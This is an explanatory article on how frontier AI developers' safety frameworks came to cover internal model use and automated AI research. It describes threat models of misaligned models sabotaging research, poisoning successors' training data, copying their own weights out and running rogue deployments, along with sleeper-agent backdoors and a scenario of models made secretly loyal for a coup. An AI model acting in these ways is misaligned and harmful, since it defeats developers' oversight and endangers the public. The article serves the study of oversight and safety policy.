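# How AI developers extended their safety frameworks to internal use of models and to automated AI research

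## Frontier safety frameworks and the use of models before release

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). These policies cover severe harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or people losing control of AI systems, and leave everyday problems to other company rules. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California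 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks rely on rules saying that if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place before taking a certain step. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example for a model that can coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined person from getting this coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

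The level of ability described in such a rule, which triggers safeguards or a review, is called a capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while OpenAI has two grades, High and Critical. Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it is near a threshold. Evaluators can't run the weapons example as a real experiment, so they mostly set easier tasks, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. Some developers therefore act on early signs to leave a margin.

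A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as access limits, monitoring or protection against theft. For the most dangerous abilities, a developer may also have to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a given use of the model is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as an "assessable argument". A body within the company reviews the safety case, and general release happens only if that body approves.

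In the edition of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted, a model at the High capability level needed security controls during development, but its other safeguards were required only before deployment. At the Critical level, a model needed safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy it.

### From training to release

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A rule could apply before training begins. For example, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a note from January 2025, urges developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building one that they cannot handle safely. During training, a rule could require developers to test the intermediate versions they save and to protect the weights from the moment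 they exist.

Testing and staff use come next, and often overlap. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, while external deployment makes it available to customers or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as internally deployed only if it is available exclusively to the company that built it. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the work the model does, so a publicly sold model also counts when it helps write the company's training code. The broader definition is the better guide to risk, because a publicly sold model can have broader permissions and fewer filters inside the company than any customer gets.

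This period can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before launching it publicly. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally. For many other models, outsiders do not know how long the internal period lasted.

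A rule could require tests, monitoring or a safety case before staff start to use a model, but that moment is harder to identify than the date of a public launch. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to others without the numbered versions that customers expect.

When developers launch a model, they add the safeguards built for customers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run misuse filters that block dangerous exchanges, and ban accounts that break the rules. They also publish a system card, a safety document that accompanies the release. A model that stays inside the company may never get one. Anthropic therefore also issues risk reports, which periodically assess the risk of its models, including some it has not released. In an external review, a party outside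 the company assesses such an analysis with access to non-public material.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) attaches different safeguards to different steps. Measures against misuse in deployment are a condition of external deployment only. For models that could automate AI research, the corresponding measures are also a condition of "high-risk" internal deployment, and the company considers the security of the weights even when it only wants to develop the model further.

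### Four ways to cause harm without a release

A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, as critics of the early frameworks emphasized. Checks before launch are better suited to products such as cars, whose main danger is to the buyer. Customer safeguards do little to prevent harm from internal models, because they are designed to stop outsiders who want something harmful and must use the company's product to get it.

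#### Sabotage by a misaligned model

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Stix and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Training may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or a model may behave well in training but differently in situations that training did not cover. Sabotage is when a model covertly damages the work, tests or systems it can access. Models can have considerable access inside an AI company because they write code, generate training data and help to evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Poisoned data is perhaps the most worrying, because the fault could persist after the model that caused it is no longer in use.

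Refusals do not help here, because nobody has made a harmful request. The engineer asks the model to fix a bug or clean a dataset, and any harm comes from how the model does the task. A filter built to catch weapons recipes would not flag a small change to evaluation code. There is also no customer account to ban, because the model works with permissions the company gave it.

The measures that could help resemble those employers apply to staff: narrow permissions, code review by people, and monitoring of what the model does, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes this comparison directly. Under the usual definitions, an insider risk requires authorised access and a harmful act, but not malice. On that view, a company can justify these controls without first deciding whether a model has intentions.

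METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the best public evidence on how close this danger is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR judged that the companies' internal agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against countermeasures, but it expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, so that finding is probably out of date.

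#### Theft of the weights

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has no control over the stolen copy. Misuse filters and account bans operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the copy. The copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

A model is at risk of theft from training onward. METR notes that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing the product, and can stop the risks of staff use by ending that use, but a trained model remains worth stealing for as long as the company stores it. Only security reduces this risk, and it has to work against outside hackers, employees and the model itself, which might copy its own weights to a machine elsewhere ("self-exfiltration"). Developers often describe how much security they need using a scale from the research organisation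 RAND, on which a higher level means protection against more capable attackers.

Delaney and colleagues think, however, that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The argument for early protection is that the newest internal model is usually the company's most capable, and a rule that starts at launch does not cover it before then.

#### Misuse by insiders

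Employees and contractors could themselves use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they have trained to comply with any request, because a test of how much a model could help someone build a weapon reveals little if the model refuses to answer. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial of this sort. But a person with access to such a version has no refusals to get around. Filters may also be off, and some staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. An account ban is a weak deterrent for someone whose access comes with the job.

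Developers differ on how much to do about this now. Google DeepMind considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient at its current misuse thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once models can automate research, the industry adopt controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most privileged access. These positions concern different levels of model ability, so they do not strictly conflict. Still, a background check covers a person's past and seems a weak defence against someone the company already trusts.

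#### Progress that outruns safety work

AI progress could become dangerous through speed alone, even if nobody steals or misuses anything and every model behaves as intended. In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The frameworks call it AI R&D, ML R&D (for machine learning) or AI self-improvement. A model that is good at this work helps to build a better one, which then takes over more of the work. If each round takes less time than the last, there is less time to test the new model, build safeguards for it or pass laws. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

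Anthropic measures the rate of progress by "effective scaleup", which is growth in computing power multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing). If both triple in a normal year, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so the effective scaleup for that year would be 9 × 9 = 81. Safeguards that the company had planned to finish in two years would be due in one.

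Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Reports that a company's engineers work several times faster with AI are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that AI progress has sped up by the same factor.

Customer safeguards have nothing to block when a model automates AI research, because the company wants the model to do this work and each task, such as writing a training script or analysing an experiment, is harmless by itself. A developer would have to track the overall pace of research and be prepared to strengthen its protections sooner, or to slow down.

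### Why automated AI research belongs with internal use

Frontier AI research depends on private code, training systems and very large computing clusters, all of which are inside the company. A model can therefore speed up work on its successor months before any customer sees it, and a check at launch would come after this had happened. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its models internally shapes what it later releases, and when.

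The gap between internal and public models could also widen. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to sell a model that substantially speeds up AI research, because competitors would benefit from it. A rule that takes effect only on release would never apply to such a model if the company withheld it entirely.

Much of the evidence about automated AI research is also internal. When the danger is misuse, testers must be cautious because attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a harmful ability than the testers did. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it counts its own record of research progress as evidence, alongside formal tests. This seems a sound way to measure the ability, since actual research is a better guide than a test about research, but it leaves outsiders dependent on figures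 that only the developer has.

Automating research makes the other dangers worse. Models need broad access to code and computing power, so a misaligned one could do more damage, and they may produce changes faster than people can review them. They are also more valuable to a thief. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security level 4, the highest it assigns to any threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost. It reasons that someone with the stolen weights and enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities.

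## 2023 to 2024: safeguards tied mainly to public release

The three companies published their first frameworks within eight months of each other. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its RSP into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its FSF on 17 May 2024.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all planned to test models during training, before any launch. They set the testing intervals in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after every twofold increase, while DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Each also said it might halt development if a model became dangerous before the protections were ready. The plans were weaker for the period when staff were already using a model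 but customers were not. The rules for that period depended largely on how each company defined "deployment".

### Whether staff use counted as deployment

Anthropic's policy used "deployment" broadly. It defined deployment risks as those that arise from active use of a model, including misuse by "internal users (compromised or malicious)". Containment risks came from merely possessing a model, and included theft of the weights or a model escaping while staff were using it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2 covered Anthropic's models at the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. The policy's table of levels puts deployment measures under the heading "Required for internal/external use".

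Anthropic's commitments for ASL-3 models were more specific than anything OpenAI or DeepMind promised. The model had to withstand red-teaming, in which leading experts would try to get its help in causing a catastrophe. Automated misuse detection would cover Anthropic's own staff. The company would also log all internal use, including use in training and research, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Monitoring for such attempts addresses the danger of a model acting on its own, which safeguards on customer use miss.

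But these stronger rules for staff use began at ASL-3. In 2023, Anthropic classified its best model, Claude 2, as ASL-2, so the rules would apply only to future models. The ASL-2 measures were mostly aimed at customers: a published model card, a usage policy, trained refusals and misuse filters. Anthropic allowed itself to switch off the filters in a few very low-risk cases involving its own personnel.

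OpenAI defined deployment in a footnote as the "ways of releasing a technology for external impact" and development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology". Employees' ordinary use of a finished model fits neither definition well, because it isn't a release and counts as development only if the work improves the technology.

OpenAI set separate limits for deploying a model and for developing it further. It scored every model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each risk category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. OpenAI therefore could not deploy a model that was still High after safeguards, but no rule prevented employees from using it.

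The beta did contain some protection inside the company, but it had no rule for when staff could start using a model. If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI would harden its security, possibly by limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. For a model at Critical, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions. An illustrative scorecard included tests of whether a model could persuade employees to run code with a hidden backdoor or to copy its weights.

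DeepMind's framework did not define "deployment". It had four levels of deployment safeguards, numbered 0 to 3, and only the top two covered internal use. Level 2 included "some protection against inappropriate internal access", such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. Level 3 called for highly restricted and monitored internal use, although DeepMind described how to achieve this technically as an open research problem. DeepMind had also not yet decided which capability thresholds would require which level, so no dangerous capability automatically led to monitoring of staff use. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

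### Autonomous action and AI research

Under RSP 1.0, a model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, even if it was of no use to someone making weapons. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a working imitation of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent across poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it crossed the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low so that a model would cross it before becoming dangerous.

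Anthropic's framework was much vaguer about AI research. It mentioned the subject only in an "early guess" about ASL-4, which described a model whose weights "would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". This definition concerns a thief using a stolen model to build dangerous AI, not faster research at Anthropic itself. The safeguards Anthropic sketched for ASL-4 addressed more than theft. They included automated detection of attempts to steal weights or alter training runs, in both internal and external use, as well as external audits and an affirmative case that the model would not undermine safety measures. Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version.

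OpenAI gave the clearest early account of why automated AI research is dangerous. It placed the ability under "model autonomy" and rated a model High if it could take a significant step towards self-improvement by carrying out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase, such as changing OpenAI's own code to train a new model that is better at editing code. A model was rated Critical if it could "conduct AI research fully autonomously", for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI feared that such a model could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement too fast for people to anticipate.

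These definitions did not match the limits attached to them. A model that speeds up AI research has its main effect inside the company that owns it, but at High OpenAI ruled out only release. With tighter security, it could keep using the model to help build its successor until the model reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI already considered a loss of control possible.

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to give machine-learning research its own risk category. A model reached the first level if it could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading company, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the second if it could fully automate the research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. But DeepMind framed both levels as "risks of the misuse" of models and described the harm as powerful AI spreading to malicious actors. It even treated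 a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself as a misuse problem. DeepMind listed protection against AI systems that act against people on their own initiative as possible future work.

### The exchange about DeepMind's wording

Within a day, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that without a definition, readers could not tell whether "deployment" included internal deployment. Normal usage and the focus on misuse suggested that it did not, but the list of dangers included machine-learning research, which suggested that it did. Stein-Perlman argued that the answer was important because much of the risk might come from a company using AI internally to develop AI.

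A senior DeepMind employee replied in the comments on the post. This was evidently Rohin Shah, one of the framework's credited developers, since another commenter calls the person Rohin. The employee wrote that "unless otherwise stated, 'deployment' to us means external deployment", because most AI researchers use the word that way, but added that level 2 of the safeguards did deal with internal deployment and that the machine-learning thresholds would require DeepMind to think about it.

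Stein-Perlman was not satisfied, because the level 2 text mentioned only inappropriate internal *access*, which suggests misuse by an employee. The greater worry was a model that schemes and escapes while the company uses it for AI development. DeepMind's side acknowledged that "our deployment mitigations are targeted at misuse only". It explained that the company had started with misuse because it seemed likely to appear first, and that it would need to do more work on misaligned models.

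This forum comment made clear how DeepMind's own people read their document, and the text supports that reading, although a comment is not company policy. The original ambiguity is harder to excuse because, according to another comment in the thread, a senior DeepMind employee had received written advice two weeks earlier to clarify this point, as the first item on a list.

In the same discussion, one commenter wrote that Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment, while OpenAI had "almost no protections" for it. Another thought OpenAI deserved some credit because, in separating High from Critical, it at least recognised that internal use could be dangerous. Both have a point, though the first commenter overlooked that Anthropic's main internal controls did not yet apply.

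The commenters disagreed more deeply about what a good rule would be. One expected that competition would make it impossible for either company to resist using a model that could do AI research on its own. Another agreed, but thought companies could use such models and still keep the risk down. This commenter guessed that a company could hold the risk below 5% with great care and existing kinds of countermeasures, but would probably need something stronger to get it below 1%. These are personal estimates with no data behind them. If companies are going to use such models anyway, the conditions they set for internal use matter a great deal, and in May 2024 those conditions barely existed.

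Stein-Perlman suspected that DeepMind had hurried to publish before the AI Seoul Summit the following week. At that summit, the three companies and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to assess their models' risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The commitments covered some of the time before release, but the words "as appropriate" left much to each company's judgement.

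### Anthropic's revision of October 2024

Anthropic was the only one of the three to replace its framework that year. Version 2.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 15 October 2024, was partly a response to the Seoul commitments. It paired each capability threshold with "Required Safeguards" and redefined the ASLs as sets of safeguards instead of kinds of model.

#### A threshold for AI research

The largest addition was a threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it by being able to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

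Anthropic set the second condition at an effective scaleup of about 1,000 times in one year, roughly two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate. It estimated that over that period the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth another 3 times. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year, and two years of that is 35 × 35, or 1,225 before rounding. The third factor was an informal estimate, and if it were 2 instead of 3, the unrounded threshold would fall by more than half. The threshold is therefore better read as an indication of scale than as a precisely measurable limit.

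A model that crossed the threshold would need at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights from theft by most attackers other than states that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected to also require security against states and a "strong affirmative case" about the risk that the model pursues misaligned goals, but it put off the details until models came closer to the threshold. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels (Anthropic, 2026).

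In the 2023 version, the danger was a stolen model. The new version added the danger that progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to evaluate and address new risks, and the threshold could apply without a model being released.

#### Replication becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic relaxed the rule on autonomous replication at the same time. Early signs of the ability no longer automatically triggered ASL-3 safeguards, and instead became part of a "checkpoint", which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it for the full AI research threshold, specify the safeguards for that threshold in more detail, and aim to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 Security Standard.

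Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger as a stopgap while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer believed this level of ability called for ASL-3 protection. That is plausible, since even in 2023 Anthropic thought a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the outside world. Still, the change turned a firm requirement into an aim just as models were getting better at such tasks.

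#### A separate standard for internal use

Version 2.0's Deployment Standards still covered the safe use of models by both "external users" and "internal users (i.e., our employees)", but under ASL-3 the two groups no longer faced the same test. Systems open to general access had to withstand intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted outside users, Anthropic would "instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring".

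There are good reasons for the distinction. The helpful-only versions that researchers use in safety testing could hardly pass a test designed to show that nobody can get dangerous help from them. Access controls and monitoring are also better suited to internal models. The policy required any version with reduced safeguards to have other controls that gave equivalent assurance.

The new standard was much less specific, though. Anthropic replaced the rule to keep internal logs for 30 days with a promise of "any necessary retention of logs", and dropped the instruction to watch for models that take unexpected real-world actions. The standard now covered only resisting attempts to misuse a model, and left the risk that an AI system subverts its operators' goals for future refinement.

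The new research threshold also did not trigger the deployment standard. Anthropic required both the deployment and security standards for a model that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. For a model that could automate AI research, the only firm minimum was the security standard. Staff use of a model that could help make biological weapons, for example, would therefore be subject to access controls and monitoring, but staff use of a model that could automate research might not be, even though that research gives a model the most access inside the company. The expected affirmative case about misalignment might have filled this gap, but Anthropic had not yet defined it as a requirement.

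#### Testing and disclosure

Anthropic also loosened its testing schedule. It kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a reason to test again, but allowed improvements made after training to accumulate for six months instead of three. It dropped the fixed list of tests and the requirement that tests trigger well before the real danger point. Instead, it had to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from each threshold. A good argument can draw on more evidence than a fixed test, but is harder for an outsider to check.

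Experience with the first version influenced these changes. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late, had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without formally amending the policy, and had omitted from its tests some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk. They were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it responded partly by making the rules more flexible.

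The policy's publication commitments still applied mainly to released models. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model. If it did not release a model publicly but continued training it or deployed it in a limited way, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead, so the public could learn less about these models than about released ones.

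### The position at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and DeepMind were still using the first versions of their frameworks. DeepMind began to revise its framework in February 2025. That month, OpenAI (2025) still described its beta framework's limit on development as current policy.

| Company and policy | Meaning of "deployment" | Rules for staff use | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
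| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Use by customers or staff | Access controls and monitoring once the ASL-3 Deployment Standard applies | One threshold, requiring at least ASL-3 security; other safeguards expected but undefined |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework beta | Release "for external impact" | No separate rule; tighter security from High | High blocks release; Critical blocks further development, unless safeguards lower the score |
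| Google DeepMind, FSF 1.0 | External deployment unless stated otherwise | Monitoring at safeguard levels 2 and 3, which no threshold triggers | Two thresholds, both framed as misuse, with no safeguards assigned |

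## 2024 to mid-2025: outside criticism about unreleased models

In May 2024, critics complained that DeepMind's first framework did not specify whether its rules covered use by staff. During 2025, four research groups complained more broadly that companies across the industry were using their most capable models for months under rules written mainly for public launches. METR published its criticism in January. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, and Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could change society, followed in April. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published its own later that year.

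### Why a test at launch comes too late

METR argued that testing a model at launch is too late, because thieves, employees or the model itself could harm the public before then. It directed this criticism at OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks and at its own earlier work, which had concentrated on the period just before launch. METR thought launch tests were probably necessary, but it wanted more attention for protections that it considered far more neglected.

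At a minimum, METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage". It also wanted them to secure the weights of their existing models before building more powerful ones, and to improve their monitoring of staff and AI agents. It said developers should publish how they decide whether to scale up, and disclose what dangerous capabilities they find and how they handle the risks of internal use. Outsiders cannot see whether a company keeps such promises, so METR called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

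Part of the argument was that a company developing a model in secret exposes people to risks they do not know about and have not accepted. METR pointed out that governments require strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone uses the results. Kwon and Casper later added that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols to the government before testing begins. These examples show that oversight before release is workable. They are less helpful for deciding when it should start, because people already know that plutonium is dangerous, but a developer may not know what a new model can do before testing it. That is a good reason to prioritize early testing, as METR did.

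METR based its case on what unreleased models might soon be able to do and on the lack of rules for that situation. It did not point to an unreleased model that had already caused serious harm.

One objection to openness about unreleased models is that it helps thieves. METR accepted that transparency can weaken security and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection. It compared good practice to how security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw, which they do not announce to everyone immediately. A company could likewise publish its policies without describing every model. This seems to answer the objection well for policies, but less well for dangerous capabilities, since a thief could learn from an announcement which model is worth stealing.

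Another difficulty, which Stix and colleagues also discuss in Apollo's report, is that safety researchers need early access to a model. Nobody can test a model without running it, and research on new kinds of misbehaviour is most useful when it uses the newest models. METR's demand allows early access because it concerns widespread use, so a small group could test a model before the rest of the company gets it. But METR did not say how many users would count as widespread, and a company could easily let a "test" grow until most of its engineers were taking part.

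### How long models stayed inside companies

Companies rarely say when their staff started using a model, so researchers have had to work from executives' remarks and the dates of announcements. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence is thin. These are some of the better-documented cases up to mid-2025:

| Model | Earliest known stage inside the company | Available outside | Gap |
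|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Main training run finished, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices | Developed, late 2022 | Limited preview, March 2024 | Over a year |
| OpenAI's o1 | Early work called Q* existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to March 2024 | June 2024 | About 3 months |
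| OpenAI's o3 | Announced, December 2024 | April 2025 | About 4 months |

The Voice Engine case comes from Stix and colleagues. The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The gaps for GPT-4 and o1 come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post by Buck Shlegeris for the safety research group Redwood Research. The gap for o3 comes from the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026).

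These gaps do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI still had to teach GPT-4 to follow instructions after its main training run, and Q* was not the finished o1. The public knew about o3 during its four-month gap but could not use it. The Sonnet dates rest on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not specify which of two versions he meant. The second version came out in October 2024, so the gap could be anywhere from two to nine months. The table therefore shows how long staff could have used some form of each model, whether or not they did.

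Companies sometimes delayed releases for the public's benefit. Anthropic had its first Claude model in 2022 and delayed its release over safety concerns. Requiring companies to release models sooner would shorten the gap between development and release, but it would also leave less time for testing. The critics instead wanted protections during that gap.

It is also unclear whether the gaps were growing. Shlegeris argues that competition has since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. He guesses that a researcher who joined a leading AI company would learn about as much as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. That guess covers safety methods and company politics as well as new models. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly estimated that in early 2026 the companies' undisclosed models were about two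 months ahead of public ones.

Even two months is a long time for a model to be in use without any rule that covers it, and a developer that releases one model may still be withholding another. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back a different model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A gap of constant length could also become more important if AI research speeds up. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page. This forecast is about a situation nobody has seen, but it explains why shorter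 delays did not reassure the critics. Shlegeris, who is less worried about the present gap, also expects it to widen if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer feels pressure to release its models.

### Sabotage that passes to later models

Stix and colleagues were most concerned about two scenarios. In the first, a misaligned model helps build and test its successors. Each new model gives the company more reason to hand over the next task, until people check little of the work and the company loses control of models it has never released.

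In the IAPS report *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney describe a similar danger, which they call "successor sabotage". They also consider outside attackers. A company modifies a model often while developing it, so a foreign agent who gained access then could plant a fault that would pass to customers and later models.

Experiments support parts of this account. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay for general readers that develops the IAPS argument, cites a 2024 study in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models. These passed safety tests but misbehaved when they met a particular trigger. In a 2023 study, researchers needed as few as 100 poisoned training examples to manipulate a model's output. Both studies are good evidence that a company could miss hidden misbehaviour, but the researchers created the faults on purpose, so the results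 are little evidence of how likely a model is to develop such misbehaviour unprompted.

Apollo's report made five recommendations. Companies should check models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's) before using them internally, and keep controls in place in case the checks fail. They should also write policies on who may use a model internally and for what, set up a structure to oversee decisions about internal deployment, share key information with selected outsiders such as governments, and prepare emergency plans with the government. Requiring a decision by an oversight body is particularly useful because it would give staff use an obvious starting date, which it otherwise lacks.

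By then, few in the industry disputed that automated AI research could be dangerous. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper from the same month as Apollo's, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose policies addressed AI that improves itself. British and American government bodies were also testing for this ability. People disagreed about how soon companies needed to act, and whether a danger already covered by their policies should restrict what their own staff did.

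### Theft, and the cost of preventing it

The IAPS argument about theft is partly economic. The cost of training a leading model was approaching $1 billion, and US export controls made the necessary chips hard to get in countries such as China. Stealing a finished model could therefore be much more attractive than building one. A country that wanted to lead rather than just keep up would need to steal a model before its release.

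*The Hidden AI Frontier* gives several reasons to doubt that companies could protect their internal models. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2 of RAND's five-level security scale, while only level 5 would protect against the world's most capable attackers. In 2023, a hacker with no known link to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Neither incident is a known theft of a leading model's weights, but the hacker appears to have been far less capable than a state, and the xAI leak did not require an attack.

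The strongest objection to demanding better security is its cost. The essay accepts that level 5 would be prohibitively expensive for any single company. Cutting a research network off from the internet would also slow the work, and might drive away researchers who are used to a more open culture. Some of the benefits would go to competitors, for example when one company pays to fix a flaw in software they all use. A company that spent heavily on security could fall behind competitors that spent less.

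IAPS treats these costs as a reason for government help. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to evaluate internal models more widely and to share intelligence about threats. The essay suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, extend its voluntary model tests to earlier stages of development. Government experts could also simulate attacks by a state, and some key staff might need security clearances. Early tests would be much cheaper than level 5 security, so a company could not reasonably refuse them because of what level 5 security costs.

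The essay also gives a reason to keep some models internal for longer. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the company can give it to cyber defenders first, so they can fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model. The public can benefit from a longer internal period only if the company tells the right people what the model can do.

### How insiders could seize power

In Apollo's second scenario, a company gains a great deal of power through AI without anyone outside noticing. Davidson and colleagues worked out a more extreme version, in which a very small group, or even one person, uses AI to take over a country.

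They argue that AI could remove a check on leaders by replacing the people they depend on. A chief executive who wants to do something illegal runs the risk that engineers will refuse or tell the press, and a president who attempts a coup needs soldiers. To calculate how many workers AI could supply, they use an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies.

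The next step depends on internal deployment. An executive with exclusive access to models that can do AI research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors. The government and the armed forces might eventually adopt these systems, which would pass their security tests and then take part in a coup. Alternatively, the executive could use unreleased models directly to hack into military systems or plan a political campaign. In either case, the critical events happen before there is a public product to test.

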